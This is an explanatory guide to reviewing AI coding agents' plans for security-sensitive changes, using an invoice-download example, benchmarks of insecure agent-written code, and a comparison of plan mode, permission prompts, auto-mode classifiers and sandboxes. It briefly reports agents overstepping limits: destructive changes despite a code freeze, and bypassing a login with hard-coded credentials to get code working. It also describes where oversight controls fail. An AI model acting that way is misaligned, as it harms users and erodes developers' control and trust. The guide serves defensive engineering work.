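# Reviewing AI Coding Agents' Plans for Security-Sensitive Changes

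## Coding agents, their plans, and the security boundaries they touch

An AI coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to complete a software task. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot cloud agent are well-known examples. A developer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent can produce working code with little further help. Many agents can also first write a plan that sets out what they intend to change, where, and how someone can check the result. A person reads the plan, corrects it if necessary, and approves it before the agent edits the code.

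This early check is especially useful for code that decides who may do what. Mistakes there are easy to miss because the feature works for authorized users, and the flaw appears only when someone without permission tries to use it.

### From request to merge

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a website where business customers manage their subscriptions, and a developer asks an agent to let customers download their old invoices. The developer can first get the wording of the request right by specifying whether everyone who works for a customer may download invoices or only the people who handle billing. Otherwise, the agent may decide without asking. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) note in *WAYPOINT*, a paper on plan review, that language models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do.

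The agent then explores the code by reading related files, looking up what they depend on, and running commands to trace how data moves through the program. Here it would look for where the site stores invoices and how other pages check who has logged in. A person can steer this exploration while it runs or ask for the findings in writing. The developer Boris Tane has the agent write a research report and reads it before any planning starts, because wrong research leads to a wrong plan and then to wrong code.

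The agent then presents its plan for approval. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the developer can approve the plan and let the agent proceed in an automatic mode, approve it and review each edit, or send the agent back to planning with corrections. The developer can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. By approving a plan, the developer therefore also decides how closely a person will watch the agent carry it out.

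While the agent edits files, a developer can intervene through permission prompts, each of which lets them approve or reject one action, such as running a command. Claude Code's manual mode requires approval for most edits, commands and network connections. In auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in current versions, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the developer. The developer can still interrupt the agent, but may see few prompts.

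Tests come with the code or soon after. A test runs part of a program with chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. A test matrix is a table of test cases that combines the values of factors such as the user's role, the action and whether the session has expired. A person can decide which cases the agent must cover, ideally while the plan can still change, and later read both the tests and their results.

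The agent usually works on a branch, a separate line of changes that leaves the main code alone. A pull request submits a code change for review before the project merges it into the main code. Copilot cloud agent used to open one for every task. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a newer route, in which the developer first reads the diff (the line-by-line record of what changed), asks for corrections, and opens a pull request only when satisfied. But according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent*, tasks that start in Slack, Jira and similar tools go directly to a pull request, so the developer has no chance to agree on a plan beforehand.

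Colleagues then read the pull request, automated checks run, and someone decides whether to merge. Another check may follow before the change reaches real users. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering. She approved or revised each approach before the agent started, tried the result on a private staging copy of the system, and gave explicit approval before anything went live.

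### What a plan contains and what plan mode is for

A typical plan lists the steps of the change, the files the agent will edit and the checks it will run afterwards. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*, examined the feature and found that a Claude Code plan is an ordinary text file with no fixed structure. Under the built-in instructions, the agent was to list the paths of critical files, keep the plan short enough to scan but detailed enough to carry out, and include only its recommended approach. A reviewer of such a plan has to imagine what else the agent could have chosen.

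A plan's assumptions and commitments deserve the most attention from a reviewer. An assumption is something the plan relies on being true about the code, its surroundings or the request. A commitment is a requirement in an approved plan that someone can later check against the code. In the invoice case, "the existing login check already protects invoice pages" is an assumption, and "a user who asks for another company's invoice gets an error" is a commitment.

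The assumptions behind a plan are often invisible. One developer told Felder and colleagues about a plan that relied on a connection the company's network did not allow. The restriction appeared only deep in another team's wiki, and the agent had overlooked it. Felder and colleagues' tool, Waypoint, produces plans that expose more of these assumptions. The agent must list what it examined and what it could not reach, give the evidence for each important assumption, record the alternatives it rejected, and attach a test or a human check to each promised result.

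In plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes a plan, and should change nothing until a person approves, though tools differ in how firmly they enforce this. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends it for unclear requirements, ambiguous architecture and large restructurings, and suggests skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes. That advice is sensible for most work, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk at a security boundary. Removing one condition from one line can let every customer see every invoice on the site, and the change may look like an obvious fix.

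A developer can plan with an agent without using a special mode. Ronacher has the agent ask clarifying questions, answers them, and works with the agent on a text file until the plan is good enough to hand over. By his account, Claude Code's planning mode amounted to a short set of extra instructions, some reminders and an approval screen. The same review questions apply to either kind of plan.

### Two kinds of security boundary

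When a hotel clerk compares a guest's passport with the booking, that is authentication, which confirms that users are who they say they are, according to Tang's explainer for New York University. The lock on room 214 then checks whether the guest's card opens that room. This is authorisation, the decision whether a known user may perform a given action on a given object. The door is a security boundary, a point where a system must decide whether a person, program or piece of data may pass from a less trusted area to a more trusted one.

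If a hotel's locks open for any card the hotel has issued, every guest can walk into every room, even if reception has checked every guest correctly. A website has the same fault if it confirms that a visitor has logged in and then shows them any invoice they ask for.

Software has many security boundaries, Microsoft's term for the separation between areas of code and data with different levels of trust. Microsoft gives the divide between the Windows kernel (the core of the operating system) and ordinary programs as a classic case. Other writers prefer "trust boundary", and the Shostack + Friends Blog discusses whether the two terms differ. For plan review, it is more useful to distinguish boundaries inside the software from boundaries around the agent.

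Security boundaries inside the software separate users from one another and from administrators, one customer's account from another, and one service from another. There is also a boundary wherever the program takes in untrusted data, such as an uploaded file or the invoice number in a web address. The invoice feature touches several of these boundaries. It has to separate one company from another, it may have to separate billing staff from their colleagues, and the service that produces the documents may have broader permissions than the customer who requests one.

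The boundaries around the agent limit its access, while it works, to files on the developer's machine, secrets such as passwords and access keys, the network, and production (the live system with its real data). Anthropic distinguishes two controls. Permission modes determine whether the agent asks before an action. A sandbox enforces limits on the files, network and commands that the agent's processes can reach, which determines what the action can affect once it runs. On the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied, file permissions and the design of the system kept production data out of the agents' reach, so protecting that data did not depend on an agent asking first.

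Neglecting these outer limits can do damage even if nobody merges the agent's code. According to Tessl, which sells tools for AI-assisted development, the coding platform Replit faced complaints that its agent had made destructive changes despite a "code freeze". Replit responded by promising a mode in which users could plan without putting their codebase at risk.

A reviewer has to check both the security boundaries that the code affects and those that the agent touches while working, but the diff shows only the first kind. An agent could write a flawless invoice feature while holding the password to the live database, or after copying real customer records into a temporary file, and the diff would look the same. The plan sometimes gives a hint, such as a step that runs a script against "the database", and the reviewer should then ask which database. But most of the information is in the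 agent's settings, credentials and environment, which the reviewer has to check before approving the plan because the agent starts work once it is approved.

### Should people review plans at all?

Code review used to keep pace with code writing because, according to *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents now write code faster than people can read it. Reviewers also can no longer rely on a human author who remembers why the code looks as it does. An agent's reasoning usually disappears once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the code's purpose. A plan preserves some of that purpose in a form short enough to read.

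Another reason to review plans is that an early mistake can affect much more code. In *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, Dex (2025) observes that a bad line in a plan can lead to hundreds of bad lines of code, and a misunderstanding of how the codebase works can lead to thousands. People should therefore focus their attention on the research and the plan. The writer, Dex Horthy, heads HumanLayer, a company that sells tools for this way of working, but his reasoning does not depend on that.

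Correcting an agent's plan early mainly saves human attention, since nobody has to read a large diff to discover that it rests on a mistake. The saving in coding effort is less clear. A post on the engineering blog Laughing Meme (2026) points out that objections to the design of hand-written code hurt because the author has already done the work, whereas with an agent the author updates the plan and runs the agent again. But if code is that easy to regenerate, a wrong premise is also easy to fix after the agent has written the code. Early correction also lowers the risk that nobody discovers the mistake. That risk is considerable at a security boundary, because a forgotten check leaves no line in the diff to notice, while a reviewer can question the sentence "the existing login check already protects invoice pages", provided the agent wrote it down.

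Some developers think people should save their attention for an agent's finished work instead of reviewing its plan. An agent writes its plan before it has run the tests or found the odd cases in the code, so the plan is a prediction, and often a more confident one than the agent's knowledge justifies. Engineers have traditionally judged a change by the diff, the changes to the tests, what broke and how the author fixed it. On this view, reviewers should judge an agent's work the same way, perhaps with the agent's own account of what it did and what went wrong.

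Horthy's experience partly supports them. He and a colleague once tried to remove a set of dependencies from an established Java library and failed, because their research had not followed the chain of dependencies far enough. Neither of them knew the library well enough to spot the false premise by reading about it. His company also relied for a time on detailed specifications and did not read the code. In Qodo's *Closing the gap* (2026), a podcast interview, he recalls that after about five months the team found the code terrible to work in, went back to reading it, and rebuilt almost the whole product. This is one company's experience, and it concerns maintainability more than security, but it comes from someone with strong reason to favour plans. In *Why Software Factories Fail*, Horthy (2026) now recommends that people read the code again and settle the important decisions earlier so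 that the reading goes faster.

Other developers have shifted more of their attention from the code to the plan. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a developer working alone who writes detailed plans, has largely stopped reading the resulting code, and relies on an automated check before merging. Osmani considers this reasonable for Chen but warns against copying it in a team with many users and an old system.

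The dispute over security-sensitive changes is partly about two different questions. One is whether an ordinary employee should be allowed to see the company's invoices. Somebody has to decide that, and the plan is a good place to do it because running the code won't reveal the right answer. The other is whether the finished page actually blocks that employee, which reviewers can determine only from the code and its tests, however carefully they have read the plan.

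## How agent-written code fails at security boundaries

Code can do everything its developer asked for and still let the wrong person through, as two versions of the invoice page show.

### A missing ownership check

When a customer clicks on an invoice, the browser requests an address that ends in the invoice's number, such as `/invoices/1041`. A piece of code called a handler receives the request and sends back the document. An agent might write this handler:

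```python
def download_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    user = require_login(request)
    invoice = find_invoice(invoice_id)
    return send_pdf(invoice)
```

The handler checks only that the user is logged in before it looks up the invoice and sends it. Suppose Maria works for a bakery, and invoice 1041 is the bakery's. She logs in and opens it, as she should. If she then changes the number in the address bar to 1042, she receives an invoice that belongs to a garage.

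A safer handler also checks who owns the invoice:

```python
def download_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    user = require_login(request)
    invoice = find_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice is None or invoice.company_id != user.company_id:
        return not_found()
    return send_pdf(invoice)
```

This version compares the company on the invoice with the company Maria works for, and sends the invoice only if they match. Maria gets the same "not found" answer for the garage's invoice as for a number that doesn't exist, so she can't work out which numbers are in use.

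Both handlers pass the obvious tests, which check that Maria can download her own invoice and that a visitor who has not logged in can download nothing. To tell the handlers apart, a tester needs a second company in the test data and a negative test, which checks that the software refuses something forbidden. Here, the test requests the garage's invoice as Maria and passes only if the handler refuses. A developer who thinks only about letting customers download their old invoices could easily leave that test out.

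Security specialists call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. OWASP, a nonprofit that promotes software security, ranks it first among security risks for APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange requests), according to *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), a paper on detecting such flaws. The paper argues that before any access takes effect, code must establish that "this caller may perform this operation on this object". A handler can contain a check and still break that rule. It might compare the invoice's company with a company number sent by the browser, which Maria can also change, or it might confirm that she may read an invoice and then let her delete it.

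Even the safer handler lets everyone at the bakery download invoices, which may not be what the company wants. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which describes another detection tool, contrasts access rules with injection flaws, in which a program treats a user's input as a command. Injection has one definition for each programming language and its libraries, but every application has its own rules about who may see what.

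### Working code that fails security tests

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents write code that works but remains open to attack. It uses 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 that security experts recreated from flaws in their own companies' Java code. For each vulnerability, the researchers created three tasks by removing a function, whole files or a larger part of the project, including the vulnerable code. They then asked an agent to write the missing code in each of the 450 tasks.

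The specifications described what the code should do and contained no security guidance. After the agent finished, hidden functional tests checked whether the feature worked, and hidden security tests attacked the running program. The researchers accepted a security test only if its attack succeeded against the original vulnerable code and failed against the repaired version.

The six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score, passing both the functional and the security tests on only 25.1% of tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional score but the lowest combined score, 16.4%. No agent secured more than 12% of the vulnerabilities at all three scales, so success on one version of a problem was weak evidence that the agent would avoid the same flaw elsewhere.

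Seven of the vulnerabilities were ownership flaws like the one in the invoice handler. Across all agents and scales, 124 of the 126 attempts at these (98.4%) produced working programs, but only 25 (19.8%) also withstood the attack. The gap is very large, though seven vulnerabilities are a small sample.

Agents often test their own code, but their tests can miss security flaws. In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a feature that imports configuration files and wrote 33 checks for it. While testing, it noticed that a corrupt file would import as if nothing were wrong, and fixed this. But none of its checks used a malicious file, and the hidden security tests could make the server run code chosen by an attacker. *DualGauge* (2025), another benchmark study, describes the same weakness: if an incomplete protection passes the agent's own tests, the agent has no reason to revise it.

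### Rules that nobody wrote down

Wu and colleagues also examined how often the agents avoided different kinds of flaw. Among solutions that worked, 44.2% were secure when the danger was a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list. The figure was 27.7% for injection and 19.9% for access control. Only 2.7% were secure where an attacker could make the server fetch something it shouldn't, and 0.8% where the program could reveal information it should withhold.

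The researchers think agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well. In libheif, an image library, the task was to write code that follows a chain of references from one image to another. Five of the six agents wrote code that stopped when the list of references was empty, a check the original code lacked. A careful programmer would include that check without thinking about attackers.

Agents can miss a protection that depends on a rule outside the code, as happened with LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own server. The specification called for a function that fetches whatever an address points to, including files on the server's own disk, without defining which files were off limits. All six agents wrote code that would read any file, including the system's list of user accounts. The real fix confines reading to the folder that holds the models. An agent could not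 have deduced that rule from the function alone, and its own tests did not expose the flaw because they used files inside the folder.

This explanation fits LocalAI better than it fits the benchmark as a whole. Wu and colleagues do not class code injection, in which a program runs a user's text as code, as a policy problem, yet only 5.6% of working solutions avoided it. Some unstated rules are also easier to guess than others. A competent developer would assume that strangers should not be able to read a server's account list, but would find it much harder to guess whether the bakery's sales staff may see its invoices.

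The headline figure of 25.1% does not estimate how much everyday agent-written code is secure, because every task covers a place where the original code had a security flaw. Among the public vulnerabilities, the researchers also favoured those with large fixes in large projects. The security test may inflate the scores, however, since a solution counts as secure if it withstands attacks on one known weakness, even if it has other flaws.

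Agents have improved on an older set of tasks. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, 186 feature requests for real Python projects in which human programmers had once written vulnerable code. Claude 4 Sonnet had the paper's best functional result, passing the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 11.8%. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, uses an extended version of SusVibes in its public ranking, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. In that ranking, the same model with the same agent software passed both sets of tests on 7.8% of tasks in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 in the Cursor editor reached 24.0% in April. Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor matched GPT-5.5's functional score of 84.9% but passed both sets on only 11.2%, so a buyer can't judge an agent's security from how often its code works.

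Wu and colleagues tested models up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer Sonnet 5.5 did much better in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), where Claude Code with that model produced code that was both functional and secure 86.7% of the time on 48 tasks. The two tests used different tasks, so much of the gap between 25% and 87% may come from differences in difficulty.

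### Copying flaws from nearby code

Agents read the surrounding code before they write, and they can repeat its mistakes. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two versions of the same 20 tasks in C and C++ projects. Similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one version and flawed in the other. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when that code was flawed. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91.0% to 42.0%, and the shares for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each fell by at least 25 points.

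These were memory errors. The effect was much weaker in web applications, where the researchers did include authorisation flaws. Compared with no neighbouring applications, flawed ones lowered the share of solutions that were both correct and secure by only 3.4 percentage points. But the agents didn't need those applications to do the work, whereas an agent adding an invoice page would have good reason to study the existing pages.

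A plan to "follow the pattern of the existing download pages" may therefore be less safe than it sounds. If those pages lack ownership checks, the new page could lack one too. In Sun and colleagues' web tasks, telling agents to follow the existing style increased the harm from flawed neighbouring code, and a warning not to copy bugs helped some models more than others. The agents often wrote vulnerabilities they could recognise. When asked afterwards to review their flawed C and C++ code, they identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases.

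### A coding error or a missing requirement?

If agents can recognise flaws they have just written, a planning stage might help them think of those flaws sooner. Datadog Security Labs' *Putting models to the secure coding test* (August 2026) describes a small experiment on this. A researcher asked Sonnet 5, Composer 2.5 and GPT 5.5 each to build the same document portal from scratch, once in default mode and once in plan mode. The portal had to let users log in, upload files, search documents and comment, and let administrators manage the users.

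All six applications reportedly failed to check ownership when a user opened a document, so any logged-in user could open other people's documents. Some did check ownership before deleting something. In Sonnet 5's default version, for example, only the owner could delete a document, but any user could view or download it.

Plan mode had mixed effects on other flaws. With a plan, Sonnet 5 added a step to strengthen security and produced more layers of protection. Composer 2.5 did worse with a plan. If the operator forgot to set the secret key for signing logins, its planned application silently used a key written into the code, and anyone who knew that key could pose as an administrator. GPT 5.5's default version could give out working password-reset tokens. Its planned version avoided this but had subtler flaws, including one that could let people who registered at the same moment gain extra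 privileges.

Such differences may be due to chance, because each model was run only once in each mode. When Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) ran agents three times on identical tasks in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, the outcome varied in 22% of cases. The ownership finding is less likely to be due to chance, because it appeared in all six applications. But the detailed findings came from an AI reviewer running on Sonnet 5, which had also written two of the applications. If that reviewer assumed that documents should be private, that assumption could have produced the finding in all six.

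The Datadog researcher acknowledges that the prompt didn't specify that documents were private. A portal where people search for documents and comment on them could well be a team's shared library. In that case, it would be sensible to let everyone read a document but only its owner delete it, as Sonnet 5's handlers did. If the portal held medical records, the same handlers would be a serious failure. It is therefore hard to call the missing read checks a coding error without knowing what the portal was for.

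The invoice handler is a clearer case, because no reasonable reading of the request would let a bakery see a garage's invoices. An agent that leaves out the check preventing this has made a mistake, even if nobody stated the rule. For the document portal, the better criticism is that the agents chose a rule without asking. In plan mode they brought up choices such as database tools and web framework, but never who should be able to see a document.

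The researcher accepted the recommended or top option whenever an agent offered a choice, so the experiment does not show how plan mode performs when a user reads the plan critically and asks who may open each document. It does suggest that planning alone does not remove the need to ask that question.

### What secure runs have in common

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that distinguishes secure from insecure solutions. They first compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a weaker model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on SusVibes tasks where both produced working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for the hidden security requirement.

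They then compared secure and insecure runs among 166 GPT-5.6 Sol runs that had produced working code. For each run, they recorded whether the agent had planned for the relevant danger, written a protection against it, or tested that protection. They correlated each behaviour with passing the security tests, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means the two always go together. The correlation was 0.285 for planning, 0.469 for writing the protection and 0.199 for testing it.

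Planning, coding and testing are all positively associated with success, but planning and testing only modestly. The stronger association for coding is unsurprising, since writing the right protection is nearly the same as passing a test for it. The estimate for testing is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.359.

Security work helped only when it addressed the right danger. When all security activity was counted, relevant or not, the association with planning disappeared, and runs with security tests were slightly less likely to be secure (a correlation of −0.194). An agent adding the invoice page might test carefully for injection but never consider whether Maria can open the garage's invoice. A plan with a long security section may have the same gap.

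Correlations cannot show that planning made the code more secure. Obvious risks may be easier both to plan for and to avoid, which would produce a correlation even if planning had no effect. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the behaviour in all the runs, including its own, and may have missed or misjudged some of it. In this study, "planning" meant that an agent identified a specific risk and intended to deal with it. No person reviewed a written plan.

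A training experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing cause and effect. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen 3.5 35B on coding examples alone and another on a set of similar size, in which about 200 of the 1,648 examples were about planning for security or writing security tests. On a set of web application tasks, the model trained on the broader set produced working and secure code 32.2% of the time, against 24.1% for the model trained on coding alone and 18.5% for the original model. On tasks in existing projects, the broader set again led to better results than coding alone (12.7% against 10.0%), but the original model scored 13.3%. Training on security planning and testing seems to help an agent build something new, but there is little sign here that it helps with changes to existing code.

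### Flaws in deployed applications

Deng and colleagues looked for flaws in "vibe-coded" applications that were already online. The creators of such software describe what they want and leave almost all of the programming to an agent. The researchers collected 9,041 vibe-coded projects from GitHub and randomly picked 200 of the web applications that anyone could visit. AI systems searched for flaws, and two of the researchers then examined each candidate in the code and on the live site. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 91% of the applications.

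Broken access control was the most common problem, affecting 64% of the applications and accounting for 339 of the flaws, about three quarters of them in server-side code. The researchers attribute 55.5% of all the vulnerabilities to "hidden security rules", meaning requirements that the request didn't state. This appears to support Wu and colleagues' explanation, but the category is broader than unstated policy. It includes storing passwords safely and stopping user input from running as code on a page, which developers should do regardless of the customer's policy.

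Agents also broke rules that they or their users already knew. In 110 cases, an agent applied a protection in one place and missed others that needed it. In one application, an agent added an access-key check to the new pages but left 11 older handlers open. A reviewer who saw only the diff might like the new check and never learn about the old handlers. In another 100 cases, an agent weakened a protection to get something working. One agent responded to a login error by adding a way to bypass the login with a fixed username and password.

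A clearer initial request might not have prevented those failures, because they arise while the agent is changing and debugging the code, often after any review of the plan.

The sample consists of open-source projects in which AI wrote at least 90% of the code, and the median project in the full collection took about eight days from first commit to last. Most of the sampled projects probably had less review than software at an established company. The study had no matched group of human-written applications, so it can't show that agents make more of these mistakes than human developers.

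### What happens when people ask for security

Agents often write more secure code when the user asks for it. Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one added sentence asking for a secure implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. For three of them, the share of tasks that passed both sets of tests rose by 15 to 22 percentage points, with little loss of functionality.

Other experiments found smaller security gains, sometimes with a greater loss of working solutions. Zhao and colleagues' SusVibes prompts already included a general security reminder. They tried either naming the exact type of weakness to avoid or asking the agent to identify likely weaknesses itself. Each approach made the code slightly more secure overall, but fewer solutions worked.

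| Study and model | Added instruction | Functional | Functional and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | One-sentence security reminder | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, GLM-5.3 | Same reminder | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Max | Same reminder | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Same reminder | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |
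| Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet | Exact type of weakness to avoid | 57.0% → 55.4% | 11.8% → 15.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet | Identify likely weaknesses first | 57.0% → 50.0% | 11.8% → 14.5% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Sonnet 5.5 | Write functional and secure code | 94.2% → 88.8% | 86.7% → 87.9% |

In some of these tests, agents told to worry about security produced less functional code, but this is not inevitable. Zhao and colleagues suspect that such agents may neglect ordinary requirements and unusual cases. A reviewer who adds security requirements to a plan should therefore keep the functional tests too, since a page that denies access to everyone would pass every test that checks whether intruders are kept out.

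In Wu and colleagues' rerun, a general security reminder did little for flaws that depended on which information to withhold or which addresses a server should refuse to fetch. An instruction to "make it secure" doesn't specify, for example, whether the bakery's sales staff may see invoices.

Deng and colleagues tested the effect of prompt wording on 70 of the flaws from their field study. They restored each project to its state before the flaw, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked whether the flaw returned. With a short, non-expert prompt, it returned in 25.7% of runs. Asking for production-ready code cut this to 11.0%, and installing a set of security instructions cut it to 11.9%. Asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped, with the flaw returning in 23.8% of runs. These figures count only returning flaws, so they don't show whether any of these measures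 made the features work less well.

Most surprisingly, a longer prompt with detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%. The researchers think the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. They tested prompts rather than approved plans, but a plan is also a set of detailed instructions, so one that lists every file and function but omits the access rule might be more dangerous than it looks.

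Specific guidance about the danger seems to work better than technical detail in general. Wang and colleagues tested increasingly precise security hints. Naming the category of weakness barely helped, but describing an input an attacker might use and how the software should respond helped more. For the invoice page, that would mean telling the agent that the software must return "not found" when Maria requests invoice 1042, which belongs to the garage.

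## The limits on the agent itself, and what plan approval does not enforce

Suppose the plan for the invoice page states the rule about Maria and the garage, and the developer approves the plan. The agent can now edit files, and the session may switch to a different permission mode. But approval does not restrict the agent to the files and commands in the plan. The approved plan is still an instruction, which agents sometimes don't follow, so other controls have to limit what the agent can access.

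### What holds the agent back while it plans

The weakest form of plan mode only tells the model not to change anything. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked this way in March 2026, according to *Planning Mode in Practice* (Vaughan, 2026). The model almost always followed the instruction, but nothing in the software would have stopped it from writing a file. For high-stakes work, Vaughan recommends creating a throwaway branch before planning. That makes stray edits easy to discard, but it doesn't protect a database that a command might change.

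Claude Code used to rely on instructions too, and its file-editing tools were still available in plan mode when Ronacher examined it in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now blocks edits until the developer approves the plan, except in sessions where the developer has enabled the option to skip permission checks. The agent can still run commands while planning, but either a second AI model or the developer has to approve each one that isn't in a set of read-only commands.

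Google's Gemini CLI allows only a listed set of tools in plan mode, most of which read files, search or ask the user questions. The agent can write only Markdown files in the plans folder, and it can't run shell commands unless the user adds a rule allowing them. xAI's Grok Build is less restrictive. It rejects edits to anything except the plan, but xAI warns that shell commands can still write files and that the restriction doesn't cover subagents, the helpers an agent starts for part of a task.

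The operating system can also enforce the limit, so that a write fails even if the model attempts it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends Codex's read-only mode for planning without making changes. In that mode, Codex needs approval to edit files, run commands or use the network. Read-only mode is a separate setting from plan mode, so turning on planning may not turn on the stricter limit.

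All of these limits restrict only changes, so the agent may still read a great deal. By the time the developer sees a plan, the agent may already have opened a configuration file full of passwords. Before planning starts, the developer should therefore decide which secrets the agent can reach.

### The permission mode after approval

What happens after approval depends on the product and often on which approval option the developer picks.

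| Product | Permission mode after approval | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode, or automatic acceptance of edits if auto mode is unavailable; the developer can choose to approve edits individually instead. If the session started with permission checks disabled, the first option turns prompts off | Anthropic |
| Gemini CLI | Automatic or manual acceptance of edits, as the developer chooses | Google |
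| Grok Build | The mode in use before planning, including one that approves everything | xAI |
| Codex | The session's existing approval settings | Vaughan |

In Grok Build, automatic approval that a user turned on for an earlier, harmless task therefore resumes after they approve a security-sensitive plan.

In Gemini CLI, a lasting approval that a developer gives a tool during planning also applies in every other mode. When a script runs Gemini CLI without a person present, the software approves the plan automatically and carries it out without asking about individual actions. A team that adds plan mode to an automated pipeline may therefore get a written plan that nobody has reviewed.

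Soldani's handbook *Claude Code COMPLETE* (2026) advises developers to check that they are in the intended permission mode, because approving a plan does not mean approving every method of carrying it out. Auto mode can support long unattended work, but it relies on a model's judgement about each action and is not a sandbox.

### One test command, four controls

Suppose the last step in the invoice plan is "run the test suite". The project folder contains a `.env` file that holds the password to the live database. Some old test code reads that file and connects to whichever database is listed there. Neither the agent nor the developer knows this.

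The approved plan cannot stop the tests from reading the password. If the plan includes the commitment "use only the test database", an agent trying to follow it may check the connection before running the tests, and a reviewer can later show that the agent broke it. But the commitment has no effect on a test program already running.

A permission prompt can guarantee that a command won't start without the developer's approval. Here, though, the developer sees a routine-looking request to run the tests, and the command's name doesn't show which files the tests will open. If the developer has already told the agent not to ask about test commands, no prompt appears. In auto mode, a classifier (the second AI model) decides instead. By default it should block an action that prints a live password into the conversation, but it must first detect that the command will do this.

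A sandbox limits what the command can reach when it runs. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, these limits also cover any scripts and programs the command starts, so they apply to the old test code. Under Codex's default settings, the tests can read the password because it is in the project folder, but they can't use it because commands have no network access. A deny-read rule, which OpenAI says keeps Codex from reading sensitive paths, could also protect the file.

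Claude Code's sandbox similarly limits where commands can write. Anthropic says that the first time a command needs a new internet domain, the developer gets a prompt or, in auto mode, the classifier reviews the request. Moving the password out of the project folder may not hide it, since commands could read the whole computer except certain denied folders, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation.

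A sandbox protects only what its settings cover, and only while it is running. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, although a setting can make this an error instead. The sandbox covers commands but not built-in tools, such as the one the agent uses to read files. Anthropic recommends running the whole program inside a container or a similar environment to isolate everything.

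A secret can also leave the computer through the agent's conversation. If a failing test prints a password in an error message, the agent reads that message. Coding assistants send terminal output to the company that runs the model, according to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, so blocking the test command's network access does not prevent the leak.

Narrowly scoped credentials limit the damage when other controls fail. OWASP recommends giving the agent short-lived credentials for the current task instead of the developer's own. If the password in `.env` only opens a test database of fake invoices and expires that evening, a leak would do little harm. The database enforces these limits, so they hold even if the agent's software malfunctions. The agent can still do anything the credential allows, including wiping the test data.

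Codex's cloud version goes further and removes configured secrets before the agent starts work. Without a password, the old test code would probably fail, which would at least alert the developer to the hidden connection.

### Why another prompt may not help

Developers could respond to these gaps by having the agent ask permission more often. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of how well people catch dangerous requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which was prevented from running.

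The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so adding their decisions to the classifier's would have made little difference. Their rejection rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. A developer with access to a real customer database might take more care. But people also seem to approve most prompts in everyday use, where Anthropic reports an approval rate of 97%, compared with 61% for plans. The lower rate for plans doesn't prove that people check them for security, since they may reject a plan because they want a different feature.

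Developers might review prompts more carefully if there were fewer of them, but the low catch rate early in sessions suggests that this would not be enough. An enforced limit works even when the developer is tired. For example, a test command with no network access can't reach the live database. A sandbox also removes the need to ask about most routine work, since an agent can edit and test freely inside it and ask only when it needs something outside.

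However, the experiment compared people with a classifier and did not test sandboxes. The classifier also made mistakes, missing 11% of these commands. A sandbox cannot check whether a permitted action is wise, so an agent with legitimate access to a deployment system can still deploy at the wrong moment. Prompts remain useful for a few actions like this, and Claude Code lets developers set rules that force a prompt even in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

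### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

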